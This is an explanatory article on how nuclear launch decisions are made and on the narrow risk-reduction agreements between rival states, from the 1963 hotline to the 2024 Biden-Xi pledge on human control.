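# Agreements between rival states on human control of nuclear launch decisions

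## Who decides on a nuclear launch, and where computers and AI come in

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This statement is one of a small group of agreements in which nuclear-armed rivals make narrow promises about how they will handle their weapons while continuing to arm against each other. Washington and Moscow made most of the earlier ones, from 1963 onwards. How far the Lima statement could bind either side depends on how a leader comes to order a launch. Computers already do much of the work involved, and "the decision" might mean the half-minute in which a president names an option or the quarter of an hour that leads up to it.

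### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, inform the leader, carry launch orders and prevent unauthorised ones. According to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), the American version comprises about 250 separate systems. Outsiders can follow the American launch procedure almost minute by minute, largely because of Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of keeping missiles ready for instant use. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), he laid out the sequence of steps in the event of a Russian missile attack.

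Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines about a minute after launch. They send the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; to Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces from Nebraska; and to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must state how confident they are that missiles are heading for North America. The system checks satellite data against ground radars, which work on a different physical principle, so that a fault in one type of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. But the radars do not detect a long-range missile until about ten minutes into its flight, and Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, notes that a president may decide before the radar data arrive.

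If confidence is medium or high, the president joins an emergency conference. The STRATCOM commander describes the threat, the strike options and their consequences, mainly the number of Russian civilians each option would kill. Other senior advisers join if anyone can reach them in time, and in Blair's account they only listen unless the president asks for their views. The options come from a "black book" of prepared plans, which a military aide carries in a briefcase wherever the president goes. The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code. Pentagon officers then send the order to submarines, bombers and missile bases in a message of about 150 characters. Crews check the message against codes in their own safes, unlock the weapons and fire. According to *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019), a comparison of the nine nuclear-armed states, a land-based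 missile normally needs four people turning keys in two separate launch capsules.

Blair's timetable assumes a flight of about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. The right-hand column below is a calculation that fits Blair's step lengths into the shorter flight.

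| Step | Land-based missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine-launched missile (minutes after launch) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 |
| President and advisers join a conference | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 |
| STRATCOM commander briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 |
| President deliberates | 10 to 17 | no time left |
| President chooses and proves identity | 17 to 17.5 | 10 to 10.5 |
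| Pentagon prepares and sends the order | 18 to 20 | 11 to 13 |
| Crews check the order and unlock missiles | 20 to 22 | 13 to 15 |
| US land-based missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | from 15 |
| First enemy warheads land | 27 to 30 | about 15 |

If the submarine attacked, a president would therefore have to order a launch as soon as the briefing ended, and the first American missiles would leave as the warheads arrived. A shorter conference would give the president a few more minutes. Some attacks might come without warning. Blair thought stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines offshore would probably go undetected for their whole flight.

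Estimates of the time available to decide vary even for the longer missile flight, partly because sources differ on what counts as deciding. Blair estimates up to seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's overview of launch authority reports estimates of under ten minutes for absorbing the information, reviewing the options and deciding. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis estimates two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time warning teams need to rule out a false alarm.

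All these deadlines follow from a policy called launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack and before its warheads land. American documents often call it "launch under attack". Its purpose is to use the land-based missiles, and the command system that directs them, before the attack destroys them. A president could also wait, because submarines at sea might well survive and bombers can leave their bases early. *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2017) argues that situations demanding an immediate decision are the exception. Successive administrations have still kept the option. Ronald Reagan's directive on nuclear war planning described it as a useful way to keep Moscow "uncertain", according to documents that the National Security Archive (2019) published. A state that gave up the option would remove most of the time pressure, and therefore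 much of the reason for handing the work to machines.

### Who may give the order

Launch authority is the legal or practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president holds it alone. The National Security Council first wrote this rule down in 1948, and Knight-Boyle traces it from there to a November 2024 Defense Department report to Congress. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule an order. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Lewis and Tertrais found conflicting testimony on whether the order passes through the secretary of defense, but nothing that gives the secretary a veto. They also distinguish the authority to order a launch from the physical ability to carry it out, which lies with crews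 who have no right to fire without an order.

Russia's 2014 military doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but it is unclear whether he can launch them alone in practice. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the authorisation together, and the General Staff holds the codes that go out to the units. Lewis and Tertrais think it possible that no launch could go ahead without the minister and the general, but they leave the question open, and much of what outsiders know describes the Soviet system of the 1980s and early 1990s.

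China has disclosed the least about who decides on a launch. According to its 2006 defence white paper, the nuclear force is under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's highest military body, which Xi chairs. China has not said whether the chairman can order a launch alone or needs the agreement of the commission or the party's top leadership. That Xi decides is a reasonable inference from his position. The Lima sentence does not specify an office or a number of people, so it is consistent with all three arrangements.

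### Where the machines are

Computers have long been used in warning, in decision support, and in the authorisation and execution of a nuclear launch. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish older automation, which follows if-then rules written by engineers, from machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data. States have used rule-based automation in nuclear operations for decades. It works well in the conditions its designers foresaw and often badly in others. In 2019 they judged machine learning too immature for such tasks without human control, because an adversary can feed it deceptive inputs or corrupt its training data. The technology has improved enormously since then, but greater capability does not by itself make a system harder to sabotage in these ways.

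Warning is the stage that relies most on computers. Software turns infrared and radar signals into missile tracks, updates the predicted points of impact and combines the data from both kinds of sensor into one assessment. More automation might help operators pick out a threat sooner among many other signals.

Decision-support software sorts information, makes estimates or recommends options, but leaves the choice to a person. STRATCOM's planners continually revise the strike options as targets appear and disappear, and they can draw up new options in a crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Anthony Cotton, then STRATCOM's commander, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot act until a person approves. This offers less protection if that person is prone to automation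 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

In authorisation and execution, people give the order and turn the keys, while machines transmit the order and control the weapons' locks. Machine learning has the least to add at these stages. A circuit connecting blast sensors to missile silos would need no AI, so banning AI from launch systems is not the same as requiring human control. Horowitz and colleagues expect states to be most willing to accept risky automation when they doubt that their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate.

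### What people did in the false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated such an attack for a test had got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the error. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Officers dismissed the alarm when they found that other warning systems were reporting no launches. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) includes a famous story in which Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was a minute from calling Carter when the all-clear came. Notes by his military assistant, William Odom, that later became public cast doubt on that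 story, which may conflate two alarms. Odom took a call about a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, which was also a false alarm, and was left wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*.

On 3 June 1980, NORAD's routine messages began to show 2s in place of zeros, and commanders read that 2, and then 200, submarine-launched missiles were on their way. The Pentagon blamed a failed 46-cent chip. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. Three days later, while NORAD was running its computers to find the fault, the same thing happened. Some crews started their engines again, according to a White House memorandum written that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*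 (1980).

In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the officer on duty had less evidence to judge by. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was at the command centre for the Soviet warning satellites when its computers reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors that the alarm was false before ground radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack. He later said that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that he did not trust such a new system. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov had no power to launch anything, but he controlled what was reported up the chain of command.

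The American officers could consult a second set of sensors, which helped them more than any special gift of judgement, whereas Petrov had to guess, and guessed correctly. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, nevertheless drew a general assurance from the alarms of 1979 and 1980. He told Carter that further false alerts were possible but that "human safeguards" would stop anything irretrievable from following. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, was less sure. He thought commanders might have been jumpier and gone further if the same faults had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Blair thought that planners had weakened the safeguards in the late 1970s by building launch on warning into the war plans and relying less on confirmation that an attack was real.

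### Perimeter

Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, used the term "always/never dilemma" for the requirement that nuclear weapons always fire on a valid order and never fire without one. Human safeguards serve the "never" requirement. Soviet planners worried about "always" because they feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill the leadership before it could respond. Their solution was Perimeter, which entered service in 1985.

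Officials first had to switch Perimeter on. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to search for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, according to ABC News's *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. If the sensors registered an explosion, the system tested its links to the General Staff. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, if the links were working and some time passed without further signs of attack, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, Perimeter shut down, on the assumption that somebody in authority was still alive. If the links were down, launch authority passed straight to the officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could then fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

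Perimeter thus automated the judgement that an attack had happened and the transfer of authority. People still had to switch the system on beforehand and fire at the end. Literally, this kept the decision under human control, but the officers in the bunker would have had no leader to consult and little information beyond what the system gave them. The National Security Archive notes that Blair was uneasy when he learned how much was automated and how few people were involved.

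Former Soviet officials disagree about whether a version without the bunker crew ever existed. Viktor Surikov, who spent three decades working on missile systems, said in a 1993 interview that he and his staff had designed a trigger that would let sensors launch the command rockets directly. He said that two of his superiors approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, rejected it and nobody built it. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes his account, taken from the interviewer's notes. General Andrian Danilevich, also interviewed for the study, said the military had halted work on such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that several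 other interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed, to be activated only in a crisis.

Lewis and Tertrais hold that the fully automatic version remained an idea. Surikov's testimony supports this view, since he had no obvious motive to deny that his own design went into service. But this is one man's memory of a secret programme, and the Russian records that could settle the question remain closed. The commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed to a newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter exists, but its current functions are not public.

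### Why a rival's launch system matters, and what states can promise about it

A state's launch procedure also concerns its rivals. Days after the alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote secretly to President Carter that it had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". The American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", wording that a State Department adviser found gratuitously insulting. The Americans had the same stake in Soviet equipment. When reporters asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert, respond in kind and set off a chain reaction, a defence official would not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

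General Gelii Batenin, who had worked under Akhromeyev, told Hines and colleagues that Soviet listeners monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear-release circuits and believed they would recognise a genuine release order. He said the plan was to strike first with nuclear weapons if they detected NATO preparing to launch during a war in Europe. Under such a plan, a faulty message inside NATO's command system, or a Soviet misreading of a sound one, could have led to a nuclear attack on NATO. Threatening a rival's command system can also endanger the side making the threat more slowly. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing its leadership, and Americans then had reason to fear Perimeter.

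States can act on that shared interest through instruments of different strength. A treaty is legally binding, though a party can still leave it. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to admit each other's inspectors, but the United States withdrew in 2019. A political commitment is a state's public promise without legal force. The Lima statement is one, and it included no verification, meaning a way for each side to check that the other keeps its word.

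A unilateral declaration commits only the state that makes it. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. That covers more of the launch sequence than the literal wording of the Lima sentence, but a later administration can drop the commitment without consulting anyone. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that lowers the risk of misreading a rival without limiting weapons. For example, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 gave each leader a way to ask the other what was happening, but took no missiles out of service.

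## What rivals agreed about accidents, warnings and hotlines, 1963–2023

The idea of a hotline first appeared in the rival plans for complete disarmament that the United States and the Soviet Union put to a Geneva conference in 1962. Both plans included better communications between heads of government, but Moscow treated that item as inseparable from the rest of its programme. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, urgent letters between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In December an American paper suggested that governments could take up measures against accidental war one at a time. The two sides signed a memorandum on a direct link on 20 June 1963, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists.

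The short text in FAS's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* requires each government to keep the link running on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. It does not oblige a leader to send or answer messages. The link carried typed text, rather than calls on the red telephone shown in films, over a telegraph cable with radio as a backup.

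During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, Washington used the hotline to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet, which Moscow might have misread. The hotline was used again during the war of 1973. Nobody can show that either episode would have ended worse without it, but both governments thought it worth improving. In 1971 they agreed to add satellite circuits, and in 1984 they agreed to add a fax capability. The fax talks ran from August 1983 to July 1984, through the Soviet false alarm in September 1983 and the breakdown of talks on long-range missiles that December.

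### Letting Moscow learn about warhead locks

In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for American nuclear weapons in Europe. These locks keep a warhead from arming until someone enters a code, which protected the weapons against a rogue officer or allied troops who might seize them. A government would normally keep such a device secret, but that December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The administration wanted Soviet officials to hear of it and consider something similar, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would also kill Americans.

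The engineering details stayed classified, and the Soviet Union made no commitment in return. It later built its own locks, though it is unclear how much the American hints helped. The episode is unusual in the history of the rivalry because one side was trying to make its enemy's weapons less likely to fire without an order.

### The Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971

Accidents came up again in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in 1969. The Soviet negotiators wanted safeguards against unauthorised launches, joint action if a third country attacked, and restrictions on submarines and nuclear-armed aircraft. The Americans wanted notice of nuclear accidents, interference with warning systems and certain missile launches (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Pacific Forum, 2026). A special working group finished drafting an agreement on accidents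 in the summer of 1971, well before the main negotiators settled any limits on missiles, and the two governments signed it on 30 September.

The result follows the American list fairly closely. Under the text in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, each side must:

- maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, "as it deems necessary";
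- tell the other immediately about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war, and try to make the weapon harmless if it is its own;
- tell the other immediately if its warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if it sees signs of interference with those systems, where this could create a risk of nuclear war;
- announce in advance any missile launch that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

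Urgent messages go over the hotline. The agreement has no end date and no inspections.

The first of these duties is the closest Cold War precedent for a promise about human control, because it concerns how a state runs its own weapons. It is also the weakest of the four, because each government decides what its safeguards need and the other has no right to inspect them. The duty to report warnings also leaves much to each government's judgement. For example, it is unclear whether the imaginary missiles of November 1979 counted as unidentified objects or created a risk of war, and a government embarrassed by such a false alarm can decide that they did neither.

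*U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, an inventory by Harvard's Russia Matters project, lists the agreement as still in force in January 2020. The public record contains little about its use in an accident. Its clearest effect was on later agreements, which broadened its requirement to announce missile launches and made it more precise.

### Two navies write their own rules

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed each other throughout the 1960s. Ships bumped, aircraft made mock attacks, and crews shone lights at the bridges of the other side's ships. In May 1968 a Soviet Tu-16 bomber crashed while flying low over the sea near the carrier USS Essex off Norway. Alberque and colleagues treat the crash as the point at which the harassment became a crisis. But according to FAS, the United States had already proposed talks that March, and Moscow did not accept until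 November 1970.

Soviet and American naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each to negotiate the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in May 1972. Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to officers discussing a practical problem and keeping it away from political attention. The agreement bars captains and pilots from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, throwing objects towards them or shining lights at their bridges. Ships must stay out of the other side's formations and use agreed signals, and those shadowing the other fleet must keep a safe distance. Each side announces dangerous activities on the high seas three to five days ahead. The navies meet once a year to review complaints.

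The annual review was first seriously tested after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the USS Harlan County was watching Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and the US Navy counted six violations in eight days, then two more incidents. Senior officers considered postponing that year's review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser talked them out of it, arguing that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach and demand a new negotiation, and that the review was the right place for the Navy to press its complaints. According to Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the delegation went but refused the lavish outings, and its hosts kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

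John Lehman, Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that the agreement had "worked very well". When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, he said, the Americans raised it at the next meeting and it stopped. He also said the Americans changed their procedures after the Soviets complained about how American fighters approached Soviet bombers. This is a participant's account, but it describes concessions by both sides, and Lehman, a critic of détente, had little political reason to praise a deal with Moscow.

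The Incidents at Sea Agreement has not prevented every dangerous encounter. Two Russian attack aircraft made low passes close to the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic in April 2016, and the following year a Russian deputy foreign minister named the agreement as one the two governments could refresh, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The agreement renews automatically every three years unless one side withdraws, and neither has. Alberque and colleagues found that the annual meeting had taken place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014.

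In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a much more sweeping text, the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War. They promised to refrain from threatening or using force against each other, and to begin "urgent consultations" if a nuclear conflict threatened. Moscow had first proposed that each renounce the use of nuclear weapons against the other. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated this down to a text he later described as "somewhat banal". Four months after the signing, during the Arab-Israeli war, the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to deter Soviet intervention. The leaders exchanged messages, as the agreement required, but they had done the same in 1967 without it. The agreement has no expiry date and remains formally in force, so an agreement's survival is weak evidence that it has any effect.

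### Risk reduction centres and launch notices

John Warner, who had signed the naval agreement as navy secretary, later became a senator. In 1983 he and Senator Sam Nunn led a working group that proposed "crisis control centres" in Washington and Moscow. The Soviet government was then refusing to discuss confidence-building measures outside a full arms treaty. It became more willing after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the two sides agreed on Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in September 1987.

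By then the centres' role had been narrowed to passing notifications between the two governments. They have no "crisis management role", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Much of the agreement specifies office equipment and how it is used, including fax machines of the same make and model at both ends, a transmission speed, and random data on floppy disks for encrypting messages. Moscow sends messages in Russian and Washington in English. The Americans supplied the equipment and the Soviet side paid for it. The centres opened on 1 April 1988, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry.

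The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres first exchanged launch notices under the agreements of 1971 and 1972. They then exchanged inspection notices under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and later notices under many other treaties. In 2013 the United States and Russia decided to use the link between the centres to share information about cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 Barack Obama warned Vladimir Putin against interfering in the American election by hacking. Russia Matters lists this warning as a use of the hotline, but press accounts at the time said it was sent over the link between the centres.

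Agreement on launch notices took longer. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice of most long-range missile tests, but Jimmy Carter withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the requirement did not take effect. Reagan proposed notice of all such tests in 1982. Negotiators included this in their draft of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), but the provision was delayed while they negotiated the rest of the treaty.

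In May 1988 the Americans suggested taking a provision requiring notice of ballistic missile launches out of the START negotiations and signing it separately. The Soviets accepted on 29 May with a draft "very similar to ours", according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). The foreign ministers signed the agreement on 31 May, three years before START was signed.

The agreement covers every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. At least 24 hours ahead, the launching state must give the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The notice is valid for four days, during which the state need not report a delay or cancellation, according to the text published by FAS. The receiving side can compare the notice with what its own satellites detect. A single missile flying on the announced day towards the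 announced area is much easier to interpret, though this does not prove peaceful intent, since a state could announce a test and attack instead. Either side can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice.

Two further agreements followed in 1989. One requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year. The other covers dangerous conduct when the two armed forces operate close together in peacetime. It requires both sides to prevent interference with command and control networks if that interference could injure people or damage equipment. This addresses only a small part of the threats to NC3, but it is an early case of rivals agreeing to limit interference with each other's command systems.

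### Promises about targets, and a centre that never opened

In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced that by 30 May their long-range missiles would no longer have targets set. The two countries would stop running their nuclear forces day to day "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries". In Beijing in June 1998, Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, likewise pledged not to target their strategic nuclear weapons at each other.

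Detargeting means removing the coordinates of real targets from a missile's guidance system, or replacing them with a point in the ocean. It offers some protection if a missile fires by accident, but none against a deliberate launch, because crews can restore the targets within minutes. The pledges included no inspections, and satellites cannot see what a guidance computer holds. Russia Matters lists the status of the 1994 pledge as "unclear", and it is hard to see what evidence could settle the matter. These pledges are the closest precedents in form for the Lima statement, because presidents announced how they would run part of their own launch systems and the other side had no way to check.

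A more ambitious project grew out of a scare in January 1995, when Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American submarine-launched missile. Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share data from their warning systems. A memorandum of June 2000 then provided for a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would work together around the clock. The center would first share data on launches of the two countries' own long-range missiles, then add shorter-range missiles and those of third countries, and eventually cover objects in space that might confuse the sensors. A second memorandum, in December 2000, required notices before and after launches.

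The centre never opened. The George W. Bush administration, which took office in January 2001, gave priority to missile defence, and the two sides could not agree on who would bear the costs, taxes and liability for accidents. Russia refused to implement the wider notices while the United States pursued missile defences with NATO in Europe. Talks resumed under Obama but made little progress, and the parties abandoned them after Russia violated the INF Treaty. The centre would have given each side more information than the 1988 notices do, including what the other's sensors were detecting. But it needed a building, staff from both countries and a good deal of money, and Moscow could withhold its cooperation over an unrelated dispute.

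### Washington and Beijing, 1998–2023

China and the United States started later and agreed to less. In 1998 they set up a presidential hotline and signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The Americans had wanted something like the naval agreement of 1972, but Chinese officials objected that such a text implied hostility between the parties. The 1998 agreement therefore only obliges the two militaries to meet once a year to discuss safety. It contained no rules for encounters like the one in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for 11 days.

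A telephone line between the defence ministries followed in 2008. Calls normally require 48 hours' notice, except in an emergency. After a proposal by Xi in 2013 and ten rounds of talks, the two sides signed two non-binding memoranda in 2014. One created a framework for announcing major military activities but did not require the parties to announce any particular activity. The other set rules for encounters at sea, which a 2015 supplement extended to aircraft. These rules are close in substance to those of 1972. But Alberque and colleagues report that China refuses to apply them in parts of the South China Sea where it claims sovereignty, and where many of the dangerous encounters take place.

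In September 2015, Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. They also agreed on a hotline for cyber matters. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage or mention nuclear command systems. By late 2018, American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the pledge, and Beijing denied it. Such a pledge is easier to check than one about missile targets because a state can investigate thefts from its own networks, but proving who ordered a theft is slow.

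These arrangements worked when relations were tolerable. American officials made successful calls on the defence line in 2018, and China placed a call for the first time in 2019. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cut off military talks. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined, although the equipment was available. Its defence ministry said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Regular contact resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

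The Pentagon wrote in one of its annual reports on China that Beijing uses military contacts to "punish or reward" the United States. Much of what outsiders know about these contacts comes from such reports, and the Chinese government disagrees with the Pentagon's account. Its 2025 white paper on arms control objects to states that create crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. On this view, American ships and aircraft near China's coast are the danger, and rules that make their presence safer for the Americans would encourage more of it. That argument is self-serving, but it gives China a reason to keep encounters uncomfortably risky. Neither the American nor the Soviet navy had as strong a reason to do so in 1972.

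China is willing to give advance notice of some missile launches. It has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, and it routinely warns ships and aircraft away from its missile tests. In September 2024 it also notified the United States and several other governments before its first intercontinental missile test over the Pacific since 1980. But it has avoided a standing notification agreement with Washington, possibly because American intelligence would learn from the notices when to watch. In September 2026 Washington announced a channel for AI incidents, which *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) assesses as a confidence-building measure without enforcement. That channel will also depend on China's willingness to answer.

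### What Russia stopped and what it kept in 2023

Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, a year into the full-scale war in Ukraine. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 missiles and bombers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the parties checked such limits. Each declared the numbers, types and locations of its weapons, and the other compared the declarations with satellite images and on-site inspections. Putin said that Russia could not allow American inspectors at its nuclear sites while Washington and its allies were seeking its defeat.

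On 29 March 2023 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia had halted all exchanges of information under the treaty, including warnings of missile tests. The next day he clarified that Russia would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement, according to Local 10's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023). Less than two weeks later Russia fired an intercontinental missile from the Astrakhan region at a range in Kazakhstan, and Ryabkov said that it had sent notice "as usual", according to Interfax's *Russia notifies U.S. about ICBM test launch*. In June the United States stopped sending Russia data on the status and location of its missiles, but said that it too would keep to the 1988 agreement.

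Both treaties required notice of launches, so Russia dropped the duty under one but kept giving nearly the same notice under the other. If the negotiators in 1988 had left launch notices inside START, as they first planned, there would have been no separate agreement to rely on.

Russia notified Washington in November 2024 before it fired an Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, so the channel carried a warning of a real attack as well as of tests. The notices continued after New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left no limits on the two largest arsenals. That week the two governments agreed to restore high-level military contacts, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). In August 2026 the Russian foreign ministry dismissed an appeal by the United States and 40 other states for 24-hour launch notices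 from everyone. The ministry said the appeal was not addressed to Russia because it already exchanged such notices with Washington, according to *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) by RT, a Russian state media outlet. Most of the evidence for continued compliance comes from Russian officials, but the United States would notice an unannounced launch within minutes and has not publicly complained of one.

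### The survivors

| Agreement | Main obligation | Crises it met | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline, 1963 | Keep a link working and deliver messages | Wars of 1967 and 1973 | Used, upgraded; in force in 2020 |
| Accidents Measures, 1971 | Report accidents, alarms and some launches | False alarms of 1979–1983 | In force in 2020; little public record of use |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Follow rules at sea and meet yearly | Afghanistan, Ukraine | In force; some violations |
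| Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | Avoid threats and consult urgently | War of 1973 | In force, with little visible effect |
| Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Run a link for notifications | Ukraine | Took on new treaties; in force in 2020 |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Give 24 hours' notice | Ukraine, end of New START | Working in August 2026 |
| Detargeting, 1994 and 1998 | Remove targets from missiles | Later crises over Ukraine and Taiwan | Nobody can check |
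| Joint warning centre, 2000 | Share warning data in Moscow | Missile defence dispute | Never opened |
| US-Chinese maritime talks, 1998 | Meet yearly | Hainan 2001, Taiwan 2022 | Suspended repeatedly; resumed in 2024 |
| US-Chinese defence line, 2008 | Keep a telephone link | Balloon, 2023 | China declined the call; later use mixed |
| US-Chinese encounter rules, 2014–2015 | Follow rules at sea and in the air | South China Sea | China refuses them in waters it claims |
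| US-Chinese cyber pledge, 2015 | Do not steal trade secrets for firms | Trade dispute from 2018 | Washington alleged breaches by 2018 |

The agreements with the best records of use are the hotline, the naval rules, and the launch notices and the centres that transmit them. None of them limits the number or quality of weapons. Each gives particular people a definite task, such as a duty officer who sends a form or a captain who keeps his distance, and the other side can usually tell whether they have done it. The agreements are also separate from the larger arms control treaties, so they can stay in force when a government stops participating in those treaties.

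Those features cannot be the whole explanation, because every agreement with a strong record is between Washington and Moscow. The encounter rules of 2014 and 2015 are nearly as specific as those of 1972 but have fared much worse. China may value such arrangements less than the Soviet Union did, or it may not yet have had a scare on the scale of the Cuban crisis. The non-binding form of the later texts could also matter. Thirteen agreements are too few to separate these causes, particularly since they were chosen by hand and the selection favours famous cases with a public record.

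India and Pakistan offer a small check from outside the sample. Every year since 1992, through several crises, they have exchanged lists of the nuclear facilities they have promised not to attack. Their 2005 launch notification agreement is about as precise as the American-Soviet one, but officials in both countries complained to Alberque and colleagues about missing notices. When India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan in March 2022, it did not use its hotlines to say so, and it acknowledged the accident two days later.

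## Why enemies agree on narrow limits

Two rival governments both lose if a faulty warning starts a nuclear war. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin built a theory on this shared interest. They defined arms control by its purpose, as military cooperation between "potential enemies in the interest of reducing the likelihood of war", its violence and the cost of preparing for it. This wording comes from Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*, a study of when rivals restrain their military competition. Under this definition, a hotline counts as arms control just as a cut in missile numbers does, and neither requires the enemies to trust each other or settle their disputes.

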